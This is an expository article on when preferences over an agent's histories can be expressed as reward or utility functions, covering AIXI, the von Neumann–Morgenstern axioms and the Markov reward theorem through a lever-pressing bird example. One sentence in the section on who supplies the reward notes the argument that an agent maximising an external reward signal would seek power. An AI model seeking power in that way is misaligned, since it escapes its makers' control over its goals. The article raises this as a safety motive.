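# Reward Functions over Observations and Actions: Can Any Preference Ordering Be an Agent's Reward?

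## What does it mean for an agent to prefer some observations to others?

A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's experience, with higher numbers for better steps. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn good behaviour from the consequences of its actions. The utility function, an older, related idea from economics and decision theory, assigns one number to a whole outcome. In the most general version of the problem, the agent cannot observe the world directly and has only its actions and the signals it receives in return. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that any goal of such an agent must be a goal of steering its own observable experience. This is a real restriction, since people care about many things they will never see, but it makes the subject precise enough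 for theorems.

### The cycle of action and observation

Interaction runs in steps. At step t the agent picks an action aₜ from a finite set A, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation oₜ from a finite set O. The record up to that point is the history, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. Two functions then settle how likely any history is:

- the environment, ρ(o | h, a), which gives the probability of observation o after history h and action a;
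- the policy, π(a | h), which gives the probability that the agent takes action a after history h.

The notation is close to that of Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*. They note that the inside of the environment can be arbitrarily complicated, because the agent interacts with it only through actions and observations. The environment can also have a memory. In their example of an agent that exchanges text messages about a light bulb, the probability of each reply depends on the earlier messages from both sides.

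In a simpler case, a bird has three levers. Lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3, whatever happened before. So A contains the three levers, O contains "seeds" and "none", and ρ ignores the history. The policy can still depend on the history. For example, the bird might start on lever 3, stay there as long as seeds keep coming, and move to lever 1 for good after the first failure. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's and the environment's probabilities along it. Under this policy, the history "lever 3, none, lever 1, seeds" has probability 1 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.63.

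Now let the bird's reward be 1 for seeds and 0 for none. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite (a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ)) and determines how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0, only the next press counts. With γ = 0.8, seeds on the fourth press are worth about half (0.8³) as much as seeds on the first.

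The expected return of a policy is the average of G over all the histories that the policy and the environment can produce, each weighted by its probability. Take γ = 0.8. A bird that always presses lever 1 expects 0.9 on every press, so its expected return is 0.9/(1 − 0.8) = 4.5. For the bird that starts on lever 3, call the expected return V. With probability 0.3 it gets seeds and faces the same situation again one step later; with probability 0.7 it gets nothing and then has the lever-1 policy ahead of it. Hence

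V = 0.3(1 + 0.8V) + 0.7(0.8 × 4.5),

which gives V ≈ 3.71. The first policy is better, and in fact no policy beats it, since no press can bring more than 0.9 on average. A preference for seeds over no seeds has turned into a ranking of ways to behave. The environment did part of that work: swap the probabilities of levers 1 and 3, and the same reward function ranks the policies differently.

### How much of its experience can a reward depend on?

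The bird's reward, r(o), depends only on the latest observation. This is the narrowest choice, and *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) describes it as a common assumption in work on agents that observe only part of their environment.

A reward on observations alone cannot express some simple preferences. Suppose lever 1 has a stiff spring, and the designer wants to subtract 0.5 from the bird's reward each time it presses that lever. A press of lever 1 is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 of lever 2, so the best policy is to always press lever 2. No reward on observations alone can make lever 2 the only best choice. If seeds are worth x and no seeds y, a lever that gives seeds with probability p is worth y + p(x − y) on average. This value is linear in p, so the lever with the middle probability is never the only best choice. The designer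 needs a reward that depends on both the action and the observation, r(a, o). This extra generality need not weaken guarantees about learning. In the quantum paper just mentioned, the bounds on how far a learner falls short of the best policy hold equally for any known, bounded reward that also depends on the action.

A reward that depends only on the latest action and observation is usually called a Markov reward. Suppose the designer wants to give a reward of 1 for the first seeds the bird ever gets and 0 afterwards. The reward must then depend on the history as well, r(h, a, o), because the same press with the same result gets 1 the first time and 0 later. The bird should press lever 1 until it gets its first seeds, and afterwards it has no reason to choose any lever over another. A Markov reward cannot produce that change in this environment, because each lever's average reward would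 stay the same from step to step.

| Average reward for one press | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for seeds | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 for seeds, minus 0.5 for using lever 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 for the first seeds only, before any seeds | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 for the first seeds only, after them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goals that depend on past observations are ordinary. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that is rewarded for sitting on the sofa only if it has been to the toilet first, so the order of its past observations matters. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a family of agents, defined by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, whose utilities all depend on histories. The "goal-seeking" agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen at most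 once in any history.

Another member of the family, the "knowledge-seeking" agent, shows that a history-based goal need not favor any particular observation. Its utility for a history is minus the probability it gave that history beforehand, so it does best when it is surprised. Suppose the bird has this goal for a single press. Lever 1 yields seeds with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1, so its average score is −(0.9² + 0.1²) = −0.82. Lever 3 scores −0.58 and lever 2 scores −0.5. The bird presses lever 2, whose result is hardest to predict, and does not care whether seeds come out.

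How much history a reward needs depends partly on what the observation already contains. If the bird heard a different click from each lever, a reward on observations alone could penalize lever 1. If a lamp stayed lit after the first seeds, the first-seeds bonus would need no memory either. Authors differ on what they let the reward depend on. Lu and colleagues include the history, the action and the new observation, while Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, focus mostly on the Markov case, where the agent can work out its reward from its latest experience.

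### Who supplies the number?

So far the reward has been a function that somebody applies to the bird's experience. The field's best-known textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, instead treats it as a signal from the environment, alongside the agent's other perceptions. On that view the reward counts as external even if it is produced inside the animal or robot, because the agent cannot change it at will.

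An agent that receives its reward may have to learn what earns it. Suppose the bird doesn't know which way round the levers are, and gives probability one half to the arrangement above and one half to the reverse, in which lever 3 is the good one. It then gives lever 1 a 0.6 chance of producing seeds, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. If it presses lever 1 and gets seeds, the probability of the first arrangement rises by Bayes' rule to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and the chance that another press produces seeds also rises to 0.75. The bird is in effect acting in a mixture of two environments, whose weights change as the history grows.

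Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent first described in 2000, does this with every environment that a computer program could simulate. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the construction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step, AIXI receives a percept made of an observation and a reward. It initially gives each candidate environment the weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments get more weight. It then updates the weights from experience and follows the policy with the highest expected return under the resulting mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected return under the same starting weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI cannot be run exactly, because a computer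 can at best approach its choices in the limit. Hutter's survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), therefore calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

Lu and colleagues take the other view, in which the agent computes its reward from its own history, using a function the designer chooses. In their example, an agent that plays arcade games sees only the screen. Its reward can be the change in the displayed score from one image to the next, so the console doesn't need to send a separate reward signal.

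The two views are mathematically interchangeable. A received reward x becomes a computed one if the observation is defined as a pair (o, x) and the reward function returns x. Hibbard writes AIXI's goal this way, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) does the same with a function that projects each percept onto its reward. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, drop the separate reward function from their framework because a reward with finitely many possible values can be included in the observation.

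The other direction takes a new environment. It draws an observation o exactly as before and attaches the number that the reward function would have computed:

ρ′((o, x) | h, a) = ρ(o | h, a) if x = r(h, a, o), and 0 otherwise.

The agent could have worked out the attached number itself, so every policy keeps its expected return. The construction does require an environment with memory. For the first-seeds bonus, the feeder has to record whether it has already given the bonus.

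The translation preserves returns, but it can hide a difference in what the agent knows. A bird that computes its own reward knows from the start that seeds are worth 1 and is uncertain only about the levers. AIXI starts out uncertain about both. A received reward can also give the agent new information. Suppose an experimenter watches by camera and sends the bird a reward of 1 whenever a chick in the next cage gets fed. The bird could not have computed that reward from levers and seeds, but it can learn from it as another observation.

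Bowling and colleagues use cases like this one to distinguish subjective from objective goals. A goal is subjective when the reward is present in the agent's observations or computable from them. It is objective when an outside designer, who may see more than the agent does, holds the preferences and supplies the reward. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) allows for both, since its reward is a function of history and action that may come from outside the agent or from within. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to agents that receive observations but no reward signal, and that instead have a utility function over whole histories. They require that function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Part of their motive is safety. An agent that maximises an external signal would arguably seek power whatever rewards its makers sent it,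 and they would like users to be able to specify the agent's goal.

### The reward hypothesis

All these variants rest on the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum" of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues pair it with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. *Darwin Mobile Agent* adopts the hypothesis as a working assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's unstated assumptions and argues for relaxing it.

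The hypothesis raises the question of whether a reward can express every preference. The bird's designer had to widen the reward twice to express fairly modest wishes, and it is not obvious that widening always works, or that a sum of numbers can represent every goal a person could have. Bowling and colleagues answer by listing axioms that a preference must satisfy for a Markov reward to express it.

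Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because the numbers matter only through the preference they represent. Changing the bird's reward to 10 for seeds and 5 for none makes the expected return of every policy 25 plus five times its old value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The bird that cares about all seeds and the bird that cares only about its first seeds have different goals by any ordinary standard. But pressing lever 1 forever is an optimal policy for both, so someone who watched either bird do it could not tell which goal it had.

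## Does a ranking of experiences tell an agent what to do?

If the numbers in a reward function matter only through the preference they represent, an agent can use the preference directly when it has finitely many policies and each leads to one known history. It picks a policy whose history ranks highest, and how far ahead that history is makes no difference. Take a bird that will press a lever twice and cares only about how many helpings of seeds it gets, preferring two to one and one to none. Suppose it can choose among three feeders, which deliver exactly two helpings, exactly one, and none. It needs only its ranking to choose the first feeder, or the second if the first is out of order.

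Now suppose that one feeder delivers exactly one helping and another delivers two or none, depending on a fair coin. The ranking no longer settles where the bird should go. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the general problem. An agent that ranks x above y above z has not thereby chosen between y and an even gamble on x and z, because the ranking leaves out how much it values each. Two birds with the same ranking can choose differently:

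| | None | One helping | Two helpings | Even gamble on none or two | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bird's score | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | the gamble |
| Second bird's score | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | one helping |

The first might be a bird that usually needs two helpings to survive a cold night, and the second might be a bird that can usually survive on one.

Economists call scores ordinal if only their order has meaning, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them have meaning too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares ordinal scores to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which topaz has 8 and talc has 1 because topaz scratches talc. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so an average of Mohs numbers is meaningless. In another example from the entry, a walker expects rain with probability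 0.6, and gives 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella scores 5 on average and leaving it scores 4. Replacing 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2 keeps the same order, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, at 4.4 against 4 for taking it.

A ranking is enough to settle some choices with uncertain results. If a bird can press only one lever, once, and will get either seeds or nothing, it should pick the lever with the highest chance of seeds. Any numbers that rank seeds above nothing lead to the same choice. With three or more possible results, a ranking may not be enough, and an agent that acts more than once will nearly always face at least three.

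### Which rankings have numbers at all?

Some rankings cannot be represented by numbers, even if the numbers only have to preserve the order. Suppose the ranking covers every pair of outcomes and is transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can number them from worst to best. The next case is a countable set, whose members can be listed so that each has a finite place. If there are finitely many observations and actions, the set of all finite histories is countable, because we can list the histories of length one, then those of length two, and so on.

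Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, shows how to number any countable set. Go down the list, which need not follow the ranking, and give the first outcome 0. Then treat the nth outcome as follows:

- if it ties with an earlier outcome, give it the same number;
- if it beats all earlier outcomes, give it n;
- if it loses to all of them, give it −n;
- otherwise, give it a fraction between the numbers of its nearest neighbours so far.

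Suppose the second outcome ranks above the first, the third falls between them, and the fourth falls between the first and the third. The four outcomes could then be assigned the numbers 0, 2, 1 and ½. A new outcome can always be given a number, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions. Any two outcomes both receive numbers after finitely many steps, and the procedure never changes a number, so every pair ends up in the right order.

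The procedure fails for sets too large to list, such as the real numbers. In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which numbers can still represent a ranking of such a set. The standard example of a ranking that numbers cannot represent is the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers, which Suppes (1955) mentions in a review of *Decision Processes*, the volume containing Debreu's article. This order compares pairs by their first number and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters.

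Dean gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose a function u did represent the order. For every real number a, the pair (a, 2) ranks above (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1) and there is an interval between them. If b is greater than a, then (b, 1) ranks above (a, 2), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap, and each contains a fraction, so every real number could be paired with a different fraction. This is impossible because the fractions can be put in a list and the real numbers cannot.

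A ranking that uses tie-breaking can still be represented by numbers. The lexicographic order on pairs of fractions is an example, because those pairs can be listed one by one. Fishburn proves that a complete and transitive ranking can be represented by numbers if and only if some countable set of outcomes is dense in it. Dense means that whenever x ranks above y and neither ties with a member of the set, some member ranks between them. Fishburn admits that this condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation.

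The difference between countable and uncountable sets matters for agents that never stop. A bird that presses levers forever produces an endless record of which presses gave seeds, and there are uncountably many possible records. Suppose the bird ranks endless histories by their discounted number of helpings, with a discount factor of 0.5, and breaks ties in favor of histories that began with lever 1. The discounted number can take any real value from 0 to 2, whichever lever came first. Dean's argument then applies almost unchanged, with the two levers in place of the 1 and the 2. No utility function represents this bird's ranking, even though a discounted sum and a tie-breaker are both ordinary things to want.

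A discounted sum can represent other rankings of endless histories. For example, a bird might compare two records at the first press where they differ and prefer the one with seeds there. A discount factor of 1/3 gives this ranking, because seeds on one press then count for twice as much as seeds on all later presses together.

Debreu's theorem explains the contrast. It guarantees that a ranking of endless histories can be represented by numbers if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. A ranking is continuous if, whenever histories that agree with h for longer and longer are all at least as good as g, h is also at least as good as g, and likewise for "at most as good". The tie-breaking bird's ranking is not continuous. The bird prefers a history that begins with lever 2 and contains a single helping, on press n, to one that begins with lever 1 and never brings seeds, however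 large n is. But as n grows, the lever 2 histories approach one that never brings seeds, and the bird ranks that history below the lever 1 history.

### Preferences between lotteries

Fishburn's construction yields only ordinal numbers, which give the order of outcomes but not how much better one is than another, so they can't determine whether a bird should gamble. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to get cardinal numbers by having the agent rank lotteries as well as outcomes that are certain. Lotteries are natural for an agent to rank because, in a given environment, each policy gives a set of probabilities over histories.

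Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that leads to lottery A with probability p and to lottery B otherwise. Write A ≽ B if A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B if it is strictly better, and A ~ B if the agent is indifferent. Bowling and colleagues state the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over finite histories:

- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The bird can compare one certain helping with the coin flip. It may be indifferent between them, but it may not lack a view.
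- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If two helpings beat one, and one beats the coin flip, then two helpings beat the coin flip.
- Independence: for all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Bowling and colleagues imagine two coins of the same weight that both pay chocolate on tails. On heads, one pays an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted.
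- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p between 0 and 1. At some chance of two helpings rather than none, the bird is indifferent between that gamble and one certain helping.

The theorem is that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on histories such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B. Here u is unique up to a positive scale factor and a shift.

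*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) applies the theorem to histories of a fixed length. In that setting, some reward expresses the preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms, provided the reward may depend on the whole history. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom. For agents that never stop, Bowling and colleagues still use finite histories, comparing policies by their first n steps. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery over histories of length n is at least as good for every n from some point on.

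### Measuring each history against the best and the worst

The proof constructs u. Suppose there are finitely many histories, with b a best one and w a worst one. If b ~ w, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, so any constant u represents its preferences. Otherwise, let G(p) = pb + (1 − p)w be the gamble that gives b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p.

1. A higher chance of the best history is better, so G(p) ≻ G(q) whenever p > q. Independence gives G(p) ≻ w, because G(p) is w with some of its probability moved to b. Now G(q) is the same lottery as (q/p)G(p) + (1 − q/p)w. Replacing the w in it by G(p) turns the whole lottery into G(p), and by independence the replacement is an improvement.
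2. By continuity, each history h has some p with G(p) ~ h, and by step 1 it has only one. Let u(h) be that p. Then u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.
3. Take a lottery that gives histories h₁, h₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and replace each hᵢ by its gamble G(u(hᵢ)). By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. Only b and w now remain as possible results, and the probability of b is p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …, which is the expected utility of the original lottery.
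4. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as a gamble on b and w whose chance of b is the lottery's expected utility, and by step 1 the agent prefers the higher chance.

The second bird, for example, is indifferent between one helping and an 80% chance of two, so one helping has utility 0.8. Suppose one feeder gives no helpings with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.2, while another gives none with probability 0.25 and two with probability 0.75. The first feeder is as good as a 76% chance of two helpings (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.76), so the bird slightly prefers it to the second, which offers a 75% chance. For the bird that gives one helping a utility of only 0.2, the first feeder is worth 0.34, so it strongly prefers the second.

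The converse follows by arithmetic. If a preference comes from an expected utility, mixing the same C into A and B multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p without changing its sign, so independence holds. For continuity, the break-even probability is (u(B) − u(C))/(u(A) − u(C)), unless A and C are equally good, in which case any p works.

The set of all finite histories may have no best or worst member. In that case, Fishburn's proof assigns utilities of 0 and 1 to any two outcomes of unequal rank and measures the rest against them. Suppose the bird's utility is 0 for no helpings and 1 for two, and the bird is indifferent between two helpings and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of three and a 0.1 chance of none. Three helpings must then have a utility of 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

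Uniqueness takes one line. If the expected value of another function v ranks all lotteries in the same way, then v must give each history the same value as its gamble on b and w:

v(h) = u(h)v(b) + (1 − u(h))v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))u(h).

So v is u times a positive number, plus a constant, just as a Fahrenheit temperature is the Celsius one times 1.8, plus 32. For the second bird, utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 express the same preference as 5, 9 and 10. The squares 0, 0.64 and 1 keep the order but express a different preference, because a bird with those utilities, unlike the second bird, would give up one certain helping for a 70% chance of two. Adding a constant to the utility of every complete history leaves the preference unchanged, but adding a constant to the reward for every step can change behaviour if the agent influences how many steps there are.

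Any rescaling preserves the ratios between gaps, so the second bird's second helping always adds a quarter as much as its first. Rescaling does not preserve absolute levels or comparisons between agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two people who rank three holidays, and all lotteries over them, in the same way. The top holiday could still be wonderful for one of them and only the least bad option for the other.

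A utility function can express any complete and transitive ordering of finitely many experiences if each experience is certain, but an ordering of lotteries must satisfy all four axioms to be expressed by expected utility. For example, a bird that judges every lottery by its worst possible result has a complete and transitive ranking, but it prefers one certain helping to any gamble that might yield none. Because it has no break-even point, no expected utility can express its preference.

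The axioms don't restrict which histories an agent prefers. Any assignment of numbers to finite histories yields a ranking of lotteries that satisfies the axioms. For example, an agent may prefer histories with a prime number of helpings, as long as it is consistent in how it ranks the chances of getting them.

### Why should an agent satisfy the axioms?

*Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on a web forum, argues that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must maximise expected utility. An older argument for the same conclusion is that if an agent takes the same gamble many times, with independent results, its average gain per gamble will very probably be close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people make many important decisions only once, and that the argument assumes gains from different rounds simply add up.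 Gains do not add up this way for a bird that dies on the first night without food. Arguing from the axioms avoids both problems, since they concern single choices and do not assume that gains add up, but the case for expected utility then depends on the case for each axiom.

Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a choice, and a reasonable person may have no judgment about some pairs of options. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory illustrates this with the question of whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If a preference is instead just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because an agent that faces two options will end up with one of them. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps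 in a preference can be filled without breaking the other axioms. This is more plausible, but an agent that meets the requirement may have many utility functions, one for each way of filling the gaps.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. It starts with A, agrees to swap it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A. It now has A again but one dollar less, and the cycle can repeat. Some philosophers reply that different features may matter in different comparisons, such as speed when comparing two cars and safety when comparing two others. John Broome answers that a full description of each option should already include whatever matters about it, so its value should not depend on what it is compared with.

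Fishburn raises a subtler worry about indifference. Someone may be unable to choose between a 50-50 gamble on $0 or $100 and either $35 or $36, yet definitely prefer $36 to $35. Transitivity rules this out. Step 2 of the proof also assumes precise preferences, because it needs an exact break-even probability for every history. Real people have at best a range of such probabilities, so a utility function idealises their preferences to that extent.

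Independence has a more direct defence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. The agent gets C if the coin shows heads, whatever it chose, and gets its choice of A or B if the coin shows tails, so it should choose as if only A and B were at stake. Fishburn notes that a two-stage gamble may still feel different from a single gamble with the same probabilities, since some people enjoy the extra suspense, but this objection is weak when the outcomes are whole histories, because a history can include the suspense. A stronger objection comes from a pair of gambles devised by Maurice Allais, in which many people's choices break the axiom.

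Fishburn also shows how independence can help with hard choices. Compare these lotteries:

- R gives $50 with probability 0.10, $80 with 0.45 and $100 with 0.45;
- S gives nothing with probability 0.02, $80 with 0.45 and $100 with 0.53.

R and S each give a 90% chance of the same even gamble on $80 or $100. In the remaining 10% of cases, R pays $50, while S has an 80% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. Although R and S look very close, anyone who knows whether they would choose $50 or an 80% chance of $100 can use that answer to choose between them.

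Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary gain. Fishburn tests this with a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble that pays $2 unless n flips of a penny all come up heads, in which case the player is executed. Continuity requires the gamble to be better for some large enough n. With 100 flips, the chance of execution is about one in 10³⁰. People who would refuse the gamble at every n usually cross streets and drive cars for small benefits, at far greater risk to their lives.

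## When can a preference over whole histories be written as rewards for single steps?

A utility function gives one number to a whole history, whereas most learning algorithms expect a number after every step. The conversion is easy if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let t now stand for a transition, meaning one action together with the observation that follows it, and write h·t for the history h with t added at the end. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t after h as the change in utility:

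r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

In the sum of these rewards over a history t₁t₂…tₙ, each intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = u(t₁t₂…tₙ) − u(ε),

where ε is the empty history. Since u(ε) is the same for every policy, an agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards also maximises expected utility. Take the bird that gives utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 to no helpings of seeds, one helping and two. Its reward is 0.8 for the first helping, 0.2 for the second and 0 for a press that brings nothing. If the learner discounts by a factor γ, the designer can cancel the effect by dividing the reward at step n by γⁿ⁻¹.

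So any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a reward of this kind. Computing this bird's reward requires remembering only the number of helpings, but other utilities can depend on every detail of the past, in which case whoever computes the reward must store the entire history. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do so.

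### Finite and infinite horizons

The telescoping sum requires utilities for unfinished histories too. If only complete histories have them, the method Armstrong describes in *Utility versus Reward function* can supply the rest. It takes any policy as a reference and assigns each unfinished history the expected utility the agent would get by following that policy from then on. The reward for a step is the change in this number.

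Suppose the bird above will press twice, and the reference policy is to press lever 1, which yields seeds with probability 0.9. The policy's expected utility is 0.954 at the start. After the first press, it is 0.98 if the bird got seeds and 0.72 if it didn't.

| First press | Second press | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeds | seeds | 0.026 | 0.02 | 0.046 |
| seeds | none | 0.026 | −0.18 | −0.154 |
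| none | seeds | −0.234 | 0.08 | −0.154 |
| none | none | −0.234 | −0.72 | −0.954 |

Each sum is the utility of the complete history minus 0.954, so the rewards rank all policies correctly, including those that never touch lever 1. A different reference policy would give different rewards but the same ranking. Conversely, adding up the rewards along a complete history gives a utility for that history. Utilities and history-based rewards are therefore equivalent when the agent knows how many steps it will take. Armstrong defines utilities over possible worlds, each of which includes the agent's full history. This changes little, because the agent's policy can respond only to its history, so only the average utility of the worlds that share a history matters.

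Over an infinite horizon, the equivalence is only partial. Bounded, discounted rewards always add up to a bounded utility. For the converse, Armstrong requires that the utility "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that later choices affect it less and less as the history grows. Even then, the rewards may have to be very large. Suppose that pressing lever 1 at step n adds 1/n² to a bird's utility. The total never exceeds 1.65, but if the learner discounts by 0.8 per step, the reward for that press must be 1/(n² × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹), which is about 22 at step 50 and about 390,000 at step 100.

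Armstrong's example of a failure is a utility of 1 for always choosing one action and 0 for ever choosing the other. Suppose the first action is pressing lever 1, the second is pressing lever 2, and the reference policy is to press lever 2 forever. Every unfinished history then has an expected utility of 0, so every reward is 0, although the bird could get a utility of 1 by always pressing lever 1. Changing the reference policy to pressing lever 1 forever fixes this. The first press of lever 2 then brings a penalty worth −1 after discounting, and nothing else brings any reward. The later that press comes, the larger the undiscounted penalty must be, and it grows without limit.

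A bird wants to press lever 1 infinitely often, so its utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the reference policy, no single-step rewards have a running total that always converges to this utility. If such rewards existed, the bird could press lever 1 until the total passed 0.9, which must happen because the total would converge to 1 if the bird never stopped. It could then press lever 2 until the total fell below 0.1, and keep alternating this way. The bird would press lever 1 infinitely often, but its total would never converge, so such rewards can't exist.

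### How one step may affect the value of the rest

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition. Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences between lotteries over finite histories, before specifying an environment.

Ranking one policy above another when its running total of reward is higher from some step onwards can cover goals that ordinary sums handle badly. If two policies earn different average rewards per step in the long run, their undiscounted totals may both be infinite, but the policy with the higher average eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Some pairs of policies remain unranked. For example, if one policy earns rewards of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the policy with the higher running total changes at every step.

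Bowling and colleagues also let the discount depend on the transition, so that the return of a history is

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …,

with every γ(t) between 0 and 1. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, γ = 1 gives a plain sum, and a transition with γ(t) = 0 ends the episode, since nothing after it counts.

They then add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery in which t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. For all lotteries A and B and every transition t, the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

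[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

The form is awkward because a preference can compare lotteries but cannot directly compare the sizes of two gaps. Expected utility makes the meaning clearer. The two sides have equal utility, so multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A),

and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

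Putting t in front of both lotteries multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). This can weaken or erase the agent's preferences about what follows t, but it cannot reverse them or create new ones. When γ(t) = 1, an agent facing a fair coin flip between A and B is indifferent to whether t comes before A or before B.

The reward follows in two lines. A utility function is free up to a shift, so choose the one with u(ε) = 0 and define r(t) = u(t). Then let A be a single history h and B the empty history:

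u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this formula to each transition in turn produces the return above. Conversely, if u has this form, then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Equating them and rearranging gives the axiom.

According to the Markov reward theorem, a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ(t) express it in this way. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor, and no constant can be added to it because u(ε) is fixed at 0. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

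The bird with utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 can satisfy the new axiom. Its second helping adds a quarter as much as its first, so γ(seeds) = 0.25, and an empty press changes nothing, so γ(none) = 1. With r(seeds) = 0.8 and r(none) = 0, two helpings score 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1, which matches the bird's utility for them. A third helping must then add 0.05, a quarter of what the second added, or no Markov reward would fit.

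Letting the discount vary also allows a Markov reward to express a preference for only the first seeds. With r(seeds) = 1, γ(seeds) = 0 and γ(none) = 1, nothing after the first seeds counts. But a varying discount can't express the preference of an agent that values sitting on the sofa only after visiting the toilet. Before the visit, the difference in value between sitting on the sofa and staying away from it is 0, and afterward it is positive. The discount can only multiply this difference, and no multiplier turns 0 into a positive number.

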